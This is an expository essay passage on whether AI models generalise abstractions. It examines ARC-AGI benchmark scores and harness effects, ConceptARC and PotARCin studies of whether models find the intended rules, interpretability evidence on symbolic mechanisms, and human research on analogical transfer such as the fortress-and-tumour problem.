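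The contest winners of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before the network answers. Two or three examples aren't enough for this, so their systems make more by rotating the grids, reflecting them or swapping the colours. A system could turn the first example above on its side and replace every 2 with an 8, and the rule would still hold. The system in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) adjusts only a small set of extra weights. It then tries several altered versions of the test grid and combines the results to choose an answer that looks likely across all of them.

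Test-time training does teach a network something about a new rule, although its designers supply the knowledge that rotating a grid leaves the rule intact. It is hard to separate what the network learns during the test from what it had learned before. CompressARC avoids this problem because it starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles with only 76,000 parameters. Because it had no earlier training, neither exposure to similar puzzles nor transfer from another domain can explain those successes. Apparently, a good method of fitting a few examples is enough to solve a fifth of the original test.

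The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, combined test-time training with large amounts of computer-generated practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's report on the third version, describes how AI companies can do this on a much larger scale. A model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model then trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. This widens the training distribution, so after millions of rounds few test puzzles would be far from something the model had practised. The practice may still teach the model some useful general skill, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that gains from practising one benchmark's kind of item mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks.

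ARC Prize thinks this has already happened to its first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally", and cites Gemini 3's knowledge of the colour code as evidence. The report concludes that a private test set needs to differ in kind from anything the designers publish.

Longer reasoning is the hardest method to classify. *ARC-AGI-3* credits it with the breakthrough on the first version, and o3's failure rate fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, when it used 172 times as much computing. A chain of reasoning lets a model try a rule, find that it fails on the second example, and try another. Long reasoning isn't always needed, though. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

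The report also states that the latest models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The puzzles had been public for more than six years, so those models had very probably trained on them too. If so, exposure alone doesn't produce a high score, and the reasoning must help the models solve the puzzle at hand. But companies give reasoning models extra training on problems with checkable answers, and ARC puzzles are of this kind, so the comparison can't fully show whether these models score higher because they reason better or because they have had more practice.

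### Games without instructions

The third version replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. On each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, sometimes with a short animation, and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. It has to explore, infer the rules, guess the goal and then plan. The first level is easy enough that random play occasionally solves it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

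ARC Prize was stricter about novelty this time. Its designers asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games probably had too much in common. This test puts the program lengths in Chollet's formula to practical use. ARC Prize also published only 25 games, which are relatively easy, and held back 110 harder ones with mostly different mechanics. It uses 55 of these to test commercial models and 55 for the contest. The first group is only semi-private, because the games pass through the companies' servers and could leak.

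Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two people finished. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people could solve each one at first sight, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a system finishes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, it gets

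(h / a)²

for that level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. A system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but it can't get more than 100% for a game. Later levels also count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

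(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

although it finished three of the five levels. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of success. But a system that matched people on just the opening level of every such game would get 1/15, or about 6.7%. The leading models' launch scores of 0.1% to 0.5% mean that they mostly failed even the easy levels or wasted a great many moves on them.

Because of the square, blind trial and error earns little credit. This suits a test of transfer, since someone with a good idea of the rules needs few experiments. But the score measures only how efficiently a system uses actions. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so a system can do as much of both as its budget allows. The human baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who gave up.

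### What a harness changes

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard one, which is the same for every company, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives these scores:

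| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. The model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In the standard harness, reasoning effort matters a great deal, perhaps because on each turn the model has to redo any reasoning it didn't write down.

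Constantin also objects to the widely circulated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. The complaint is fair, but the article's title overcorrects. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points above Sol, and the adapter then added 37. OpenAI had already tried two settings with Sol, retaining reasoning and condensing histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. With the two settings, Sol solved all six levels. But even three times Sol's score would be far below Astra's.

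Whether the adapter is fair depends on what it adds. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This rule seems right. A person remembers what they worked out a moment ago, and a test of whether a system can discover rules isn't meant to measure how well it takes notes. The standard harness imposes that extra demand, so it probably understates what Astra can do, although it is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms.

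Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness evidently contained a strategy that worked for some games but didn't help with others.

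*ARC-AGI-3* also concludes that models have no trouble perceiving the grids, since one could do so well with the right help. That doesn't quite follow, because the Duke harness let the model run code on its past observations, which could have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that performance on the test depends on perception, not planning. If so, some of the early failures had little to do with abstraction.

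Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what has already happened, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema and 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test. The harness leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model must already have had the necessary ability in some form and needed prompting to use it. But the researchers reran games that went badly and kept the better score. They also used only the public games because, as *Schema* (2026) explains, ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use. ARC Prize ignores all scores on public games. To show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

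### New rules or a familiar format?

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games in compact symbolic form, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to track the state of a game and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Earlier models had often failed to work out how a game worked. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 recorded attempts, one common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", where a model saw what a single action did but still misunderstood the game.

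A rule such as "a pushed block slides until it hits something" (an invented example) describes a relation and omits the block's colour and position. A model that finds such a rule on one level and uses it on the next, where the layout is different, has transferred the rule within the game. The small number of actions is better evidence of this transfer than the model's notes, because a model could write down a rule and then play by some other method.

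There is a good case that Astra adapts to new rules. Most of the mechanics in the semi-private games don't occur in the public ones. A model couldn't succeed by replaying old solutions, and it had little room for trial and error.

The other reading is that the model was already familiar with the format. Astra came out five months after the public games, which was long enough for a company to generate thousands of imitations and train on them. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. There's no direct evidence that OpenAI did this. If it did, the practice could have taught the model things that help in almost every game, such as that the first level introduces the controls, or that it's useful to try each key once first. The model would still have to discover the rules of each private game, so both readings could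 be true.

They predict different results on tests in another format, and one past case offers evidence. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, or 54% with a harness that had it check and refine its answers. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.4% on it. What the models had learned about grid puzzles barely helped them in grid games, at least with the standard harness's limited memory and a scoring rule that penalises wasted moves. This fits the view of Chollet's group that models' reasoning depends on how well their training covers a domain.

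ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Existing models' first-day scores will be more informative about transfer than later ones, because no company will have had a chance to practise. A high score would be hard to attribute to familiarity with the format, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the new test will change both the format and the ability it measures.

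## When the answer is right, has the model found the intended rule?

ARC Prize marks only the grids that a system produces, so a correct grid doesn't show whether the system found the relation the designer intended or another pattern that happened to give the same answer. Psychologists distinguish performance, the observed score, from competence, the underlying ability that testers want the score to indicate.

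A model can answer correctly without finding the intended rule, or find the rule and still answer incorrectly. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who does well only by cheating with a knowledgeable student who fails because of anxiety. They complain that people who study language models nearly always look for the first kind of case and rarely for the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible example of the second, in which a model that can't reply in the format a test requires may still assign a higher probability to the right answer. Experiments with ARC-like puzzles have found both kinds of mismatch, sometimes in the same model.

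### Asking models for their rules

ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, is a set of simpler puzzles in ARC's format. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test items. The designers wanted the puzzles to be easy for people, so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect trouble with the concept than with a complicated puzzle.

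In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Mitchell, gave these items to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are reasoning models that their developers have since replaced. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, and o3 also ran at low effort, but none ran at high effort. Each model had to return a grid and state its rule in words.

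The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captured the designer's concept, an unintended rule fitted all the examples without capturing it, and an incorrect rule didn't fit the examples. This takes some judgement, but when four people classified the same 192 rules separately, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average.

When the grids came as digits and the models could run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the items right, slightly more than people (73%). But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's.

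One ConceptARC puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Here is an invented version, with digits for colours:

```
Example 1    2 4 7  →  4
Example 2    8 5 1  →  5
Test         3 6 9  →  ?
```

The intended answer is 6. Claude's rule for the real puzzle was, roughly, to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. In the invented version every value occurs once, so the rule returns the second smallest of the three. That is 4 in the first example, 5 in the second and 6 in the test. The rule is right every time, although it ignores position. If the test row were 6 3 9, the value in the middle position would be 3, but Claude's rule would give 6.

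The digits are only labels for colours, so a rule that depends on their size would fail if someone renumbered the colours. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of such a rule, since red isn't greater than blue.

Some unintended rules are harder to expose. In one puzzle, shapes overlap and the solver has to find the bottom one. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This presumably works because the shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells. Beger and colleagues note that the rule would also give the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids, so scoring the model on those wouldn't have revealed it.

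### What accuracy hides

Unintended rules often give wrong answers. The detailed figures for o3, with digits and Python, imply that it stated an intended rule for about 275 items and got 264 of them right, or 96%. For about 137 items it stated an unintended rule that fitted every example, and it got only 76 of those right, or 55%. These errors rarely came from misapplying the rule, since o3's grids matched its stated rules 98% of the time.

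The same figures show how often each model found the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The table compares this rate with ordinary accuracy for models run at medium effort with Python.

| Model and format | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
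| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 was 21 points more accurate than Claude but no better at finding the intended rule. A few of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format. Accepting them would raise Claude's accuracy to 59.2%, still well below o3's.

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects in slightly the wrong place or mixed up the codes for the colours. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could then use image-processing software. Reading and redrawing a picture is an auxiliary demand, so scoring only the grids would have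 underestimated how often the models understood the puzzle. Images also made the rule itself harder to find, since every model found fewer intended rules with images than with digits.

### Gaps in the comparison with people

The size of the gap between o3's 27% and the human 7% is uncertain. The human data came from the original ConceptARC study, which asked people for a rule only when they had solved the item. About 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving them out raises the human figure from about 7% to 9%. If every one of those answers relied on an unintended or incorrect rule, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, because many of these people probably just didn't bother to explain themselves.

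People also saw images, while the models in this comparison saw digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use some of the same numerical shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They reply that others had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whether or not people would use those shortcuts. This seems right, but it doesn't show that models rely on shortcuts more than people do.

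The models' rules weren't stable either. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 items without Python, its overall results hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the items. A single run is therefore some evidence of a model's general tendencies, but little evidence of how it will treat a particular puzzle.

Beger and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a newer model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has also since replaced. They swapped the digits in ARC's public evaluation puzzles for symbols such as `!`, `?` and `&`. Over two runs at medium effort, the model's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 17% and 13% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to the usual digits by training on ARC. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, which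 would lower the scores even if the model used no shortcut. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its successes there can't have depended on treating colours as numbers.

### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more than apply it to one new grid. *PotARCin*, a benchmark that Beger, Yi and Mitchell released in September 2026, tests five other uses. The last column of the table shows each use with the puzzle invented earlier, in which the larger shape takes the colour of a single square and the square disappears.

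| Use | What the model has to do | In the invented puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Write code that recolours the larger shape and erases the square |
| Classification | Say which of five pairs of grids follow the rule | Reject a pair in which the shape kept its old colour |
| Generation | Make up a new pair | Draw a shape and a square, then the result |
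| Editing | Repair a faulty pair | Correct a shape that has turned the wrong colour |
| Inversion | Find an input that would give a certain output | Starting from a red shape, draw one in another colour and add a red square |

For each puzzle, the researchers have one program that generates new examples and another that checks answers. They tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, mostly at low reasoning effort. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the first three models in the table. The fourth column gives the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five uses, and the last column gives what that share would have been if its failures on the five had been unrelated.

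| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Average over the five uses | All five | All five, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 83.4% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 79.3% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 73.0% | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 61.8% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

Models scored 25 to 52 points lower when they had to pass all five uses than they did on ordinary puzzles. This stricter measure also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 was the least accurate model on ordinary puzzles, but it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at passing all five uses.

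However, much of the fall comes from requiring all five uses to be right. A solver that gets each use right 90% of the time, and makes independent errors, will get all five right on only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of puzzles. GPT-5.4's average accuracy over the five uses was only 3.5 points below its ordinary accuracy, and Kimi's was almost ten points above.

GPT-5.4's score of 46.6% lies between two extremes. If its failures were unrelated, it would pass

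0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 34%

of the puzzles. If it either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it, and never slipped, the failures would all fall on the same puzzles. It would then pass all five about as often as it passed the hardest use, definition, which was 73.6% of the time. The actual score is closer to the first extreme, so GPT-5.4 often managed some uses of a rule and failed others.

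That could mean that the model's grasp of a rule depends on the use, or that it makes a fair number of random mistakes. To find out which, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. Trying five different uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single use five times did so in 20.2%, about four-fifths as often. When the researchers left out generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, at least, most of the failures seem to come from general unreliability, and changing the use adds only a little.

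*PotARCin* also has no human scores for the five uses. People who understand the rules can still make slips, and without knowing how often they would pass all five, we can't say whether 46.6% is far below their score.

### New puzzles and contradicted rules

The models may have trained on ARC's public puzzles, so the researchers also made 50 new ones by hand. They kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it. On these, the models passed all five uses 1% to 8% of the time. Their ordinary accuracy was also lower, between 17% and 64%. The researchers think the new puzzles are somewhat harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so the drop can't be attributed to novelty alone.

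Definition was the hardest use, with scores of 6% to 25%, and a model's score on it limits how often that model can pass all five. Definition is also the most heavily checked use, because a program has to be right on many generated grids, while an inversion has to be right on only one. The low scores still show a real weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 64% of the new puzzles but wrote a correct program for only 25%. Most failed programs ran without errors but returned a wrong grid, so poor coding isn't the main explanation.

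The paper reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The researchers took the cases in which a model's program solved all of a puzzle's original examples and its test grid, then compared the program with the model's answers in classification, generation and inversion. When one of those answers was wrong, the program agreed with it only 21.1% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 17.1% on the new ones. In most of these cases, the model would have avoided the mistake by following its own program.

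Low agreement is close to guaranteed here, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The frequency of the mistakes is more informative. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the paper's counts imply that the models gave a wrong answer that contradicted their own program about 7% of the time. Wrong answers were more common for generation, at 16%.

The models also did each task in a separate conversation, so a model classifying pairs couldn't consult the program it had written and had to infer the rule again from the examples. Models often state a different kind of rule when they see the same ConceptARC item again, so some of these contradictions probably come from inferring a different rule the second time rather than ignoring the first.

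More reasoning might also help. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five uses on 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with its thinking budget and 21.8% without it, so the other models' low-effort scores may understate what they can do.

### Looking inside the models

The evidence so far comes from what models write. A model's stated rule usually matches its grid, but the model could have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to describe it. People's explanations have the same problem, but with models researchers can also examine the computation.

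A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in every layer. *Probing* tests what information the activations contain. Researchers collect activations from many inputs and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from them. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish pairs of stories with the same structure from pairs that only shared words. In the middle layers of a Qwen2.5 model, the probes were right 82.9% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing.

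A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Patching* tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on one prompt, copy some of its activations into a run on another prompt, and see whether the output changes. If it does, those activations affect the answer.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) compared activations across many puzzles. They built a program that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles and used it to make ConceptARC-100, with 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an operation on them, such as recolouring or moving. Someone who wasn't told the puzzles' concepts identified the concept correctly 96.75% of the time.

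The researchers recorded the model's activations just after it had read the three examples. They compared the activations for one puzzle with those for a second puzzle with the same operation and a third with a different operation, and counted how often the first was closer to the second than to the third. If activations were unrelated to the operation, this would happen 50% of the time. In Qwen3.5-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, the figure for operations peaked at 73.4% across the model's layers. In the same layer, it was 64.5% for concepts and 62.5% for layouts. The figure for operations barely fell, to 71.6%, when the researchers compared only visually similar puzzles, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to puzzles with the same operation looking alike.

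The model therefore groups puzzles by something more general than their appearance, though the grouping follows the designers' concepts less closely. "Move the object" is also an abstraction, since it applies across many layouts, and it is arguably more useful than "inside and outside" for producing a grid. Mondorf and colleagues point out that their evidence is only correlational, because they didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed. They also recorded the activations before the model had written any reasoning, so the result doesn't show what rule it eventually settled on.

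Each puzzle in ConceptARC-100 has ten test grids, far more than usual. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight reasoning models the researchers tested, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. As with *PotARCin*, requiring many passes lowers the score by itself. If the model had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles. If it had a perfect rule for some puzzles and nothing for the rest, it would solve all ten in 63.5%. The actual score falls between these, so the model seems to have had reliable rules for some puzzles and rules that worked only some of the time for many others. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

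### Having a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues looked for where analogies go wrong. They used items such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …", where the answer is George Orwell. To rule out other explanations, they kept only items for which the model could recall both facts but couldn't get the answer from the second half alone. Their models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, are small and long superseded.

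The researchers read the activations by copying them into a second prompt that asked the model to describe them. When the model answered correctly, its activations usually contained facts about the individual names as well as the relation between them, "author of". When it answered wrongly, the facts were still there but the relation was more often missing.

Missing relations didn't explain all the failures. The researchers replaced the first half of each failed item with one from a solved item with the same relation, such as a different book and its author. This corrected 32% to 38% of the failures, depending on the model. In the items that still failed, they copied the activations for the second name, where the relation should be, to the word "as", which links the two halves. This corrected 26% to 38% of them. In those cases the model apparently had the relation but hadn't carried it over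 to the new name.

The second range is the best result from any combination of layers, so it is probably a little generous. Between 38% and 50% of the original failures remained after both repairs. The experiment still gives fairly good evidence that encoding a relation and applying it are separate steps, and that a model can fail at either. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly find an analogy easy to complete once they have the relation. With ConceptARC's images, models also produced the intended rule but the wrong grid, although much of this was due to difficulty with visual input.

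### A circuit that handles symbols

Researchers have traced most of the steps a model takes to apply a much simpler rule. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B groups of three arbitrary words. In some prompts the third word repeated the first (ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). After two examples, the model completed a third group correctly 95% of the time. The words were random, so it couldn't rely on having seen them together.

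The researchers compared pairs of prompts like these:

```
Prompt 1 (ABA)    cup lamp cup    tree shoe tree    road fish ?
Prompt 2 (ABB)    lamp cup cup    shoe tree tree    fish road ?
```

The right answer to both prompts is "road", which repeats the first word of its group in prompt 1 and the second word in prompt 2. Suppose we copy part of the model's activations from prompt 2 into its run on prompt 1. The answer should stay the same if that part represents the word "road", but move towards "fish" if it represents the rule "repeat the second word".

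Yang and colleagues found components that had the second effect, and they describe three stages. Some components in the early layers replace each word with its role in the pattern, A or B. Some in the middle layers then predict which role comes next, and some in the later layers look up the word that has that role in the current group. This is very close to using a variable in a program, and it is direct evidence that a language model can follow a rule that doesn't depend on the particular words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on a task of this kind also develop components that assign roles.

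*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* finds the same three stages in a small model, Gemma 2-2B, before the model performs well. After one example of the ABA pattern, the model was right 17% of the time. When the researcher copied in activations from a run with ten examples, accuracy rose to 88%. Some of that gain may come from copying the answer, because activations from the last stage alone raised accuracy to 67%. The further rise to 88% suggests that the earlier stages also worked but had received too weak a signal, in which case the model's low score understated its ability.

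Repeating a word is far simpler than anything in ARC, and nobody has traced a comparable mechanism for a rule such as "recolour the objects inside the frame". The circuit shows that a language model can have such an abstraction, which some critics had doubted, but it does not show how often models use one on harder puzzles.

### Does an abstraction have to be humanlike?

Unintended rules still fit the examples, as "replace the last letter with *d*" did in the letter-string puzzle, so Beger and colleagues don't call them wrong. Some of these rules also look sensible. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to change a cell if it touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Reaching the edge is arguably a precise definition of "outside", since an area is outside a closed outline exactly when one can get from it to the edge without crossing the outline.

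*PotARCin* has a related problem because it treats any pair of grids that breaks the designer's rule as faulty, even when another rule that fits the examples would allow it. On the new puzzles, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed. The researchers acknowledge that some of these answers may have been valid under a different rule.

People seem less likely to go wrong by finding an unintended rule that fits every example. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of wrong answers that people gave to ARC puzzles. They had a language model edit a few lines of a correct program until it reproduced a person's wrong grid, which worked for about half of the answers. Of the answers they could reproduce, 1.7% came from a rule that fitted every example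 and 20.9% from a rule that fitted only some. By contrast, 52% of o3's wrong grids on ConceptARC, in the version with digits, came with a rule that fitted every example.

The two figures come from different puzzles, and the search started from the intended rule, so it could easily have missed human rules that were very different from it. The gap is still large enough to suggest that people and puzzle designers tend to agree on which rule is natural, and that models share this preference less. However, LeGris and colleagues found that people and models both tended to oversimplify, for instance by always flipping a pattern the same way when the puzzle required choosing among eight rotations and reflections.

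Critics also say that researchers hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this "anthropofabulation", a borrowed term for judging others against an inflated picture of human ability. It describes researchers who excuse people's errors as slips but treat a model's errors as evidence that it lacks the ability. The criticism applies fairly well to any requirement of five perfect answers in a row that hasn't been tested on people. It applies less to the ConceptARC results, which compare the rules behind people's and models' correct answers.

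Whether a rule has to be humanlike depends on what the test is for. Beger and colleagues argue that people need to share a model's concepts to work with it and understand its explanations, but accept that unfamiliar patterns can be an advantage in science, such as in the study of protein sequences. For transfer, it matters more whether a rule keeps working when the surface details change. Gemini's definition of "outside" would work with other colours, shapes and sizes of grid, while Claude's rule about the second-smallest number would fail if someone renumbered the colours. Testers can check this by changing those details, without deciding whether a person would have thought of the rule.

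## How well do people and models carry ideas between distant domains?

In letter-string and grid puzzles, the examples appear beside the problem, and the solver knows they are relevant. In ordinary life, a helpful idea may come from a completely different subject, and nobody points it out. People often fail to think of it even when they know it well, so a model's failures are harder to interpret.

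### The fortress and the tumour

Much of the evidence about people involves a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker described in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

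In *Analogical Problem Solving*, the psychologists Gick and Holyoak (1980) first had students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the ruler has mined them so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all arrive at the same time.

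The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. The match isn't perfect, since the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue. At a slightly more abstract level, though, both situations rule out a direct attack at full strength.

The table shows how many people found the solution, or part of it, in three of the experiments.

| What people read | Did the experimenters say it might help? | Found the solution |
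|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones, from memory | Yes | 92% |
| The same three stories, from memory | No | 20% |
| Fortress story alone, from memory | No | 41% |
| The same people as in the row above | Yes, on a further attempt | 76% in total |

In the parade story, the general again sends small groups down all the roads, but only so that the whole country can see a parade. This story helped fewer people, which fits Gentner's view that a good analogy depends on a connected system of causes.

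The success rate was 92% among people who got a hint and 20% among those who didn't, though the groups were small, with 12 and 15 people respectively. Forgetting can't explain the gap, because both groups recalled about 33 of the fortress story's 43 statements when the experimenters asked them to write it down. Of the 15 people who got no hint, 12 said that it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories.

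Extra time doesn't explain the effect of the hint either. Ten other people read an irrelevant story between attempts at the problem, and nobody who had missed the solution before the story found it afterwards. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped.

Gick and Holyoak concluded that noticing an analogy and applying it are separate steps, and that people mostly fail at noticing. Nearly everyone could apply the analogy once told that one of the stories might be useful, even though the hint didn't explain how the story matched the problem. Novick and Holyoak (1991) note that researchers have often studied how people retrieve a source from memory by comparing those who get a hint with those who don't.

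### Comparing two stories

In 1983, Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories with the same solution. One was the fortress story, and in the other, firefighters put out a large blaze by spraying it from several sides at once. People summarised both stories and described how they were alike. Other groups did the same with one of these stories and an unrelated one. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that people who had read two matching stories were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after the hint.

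Gick and Holyoak's explanation is that comparing the stories leads people to form a schema, such as "if one strong force would do damage, use several weak ones from different directions". People can then recall the schema when they meet a new problem, without having to recall a general or a fire. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) reported that the quality of people's schemas predicted how well they transferred the solution.

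Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that people learning to negotiate did markedly better when they compared two cases than when they studied the same two cases separately. The comparison itself therefore seems to matter, not just having two chances to remember something useful.

### Do people really transfer ideas this far?

Even the modest success rate without a hint may overstate how often people notice an analogy on their own. About 10% of people solve the tumour problem without reading any story, so if 30% solve it after reading one, perhaps only 20% have noticed the analogy. Holyoak and Koh add that participants had read the story in the same session and may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to use it. In a 1986 study by Spencer and Weisberg, the story didn't help when the problem came after a delay or in a different setting.

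The advantage of reading two matching stories is harder to dismiss this way, since both groups had equal reason to suspect a connection. But Holyoak and Koh point out that people who read two stories may have used a schema rather than remembered a particular story. To test whether people would spontaneously use a single case, they studied students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and read about a broken filament inside a sealed lightbulb. A strong laser could mend the filament but would break the glass.

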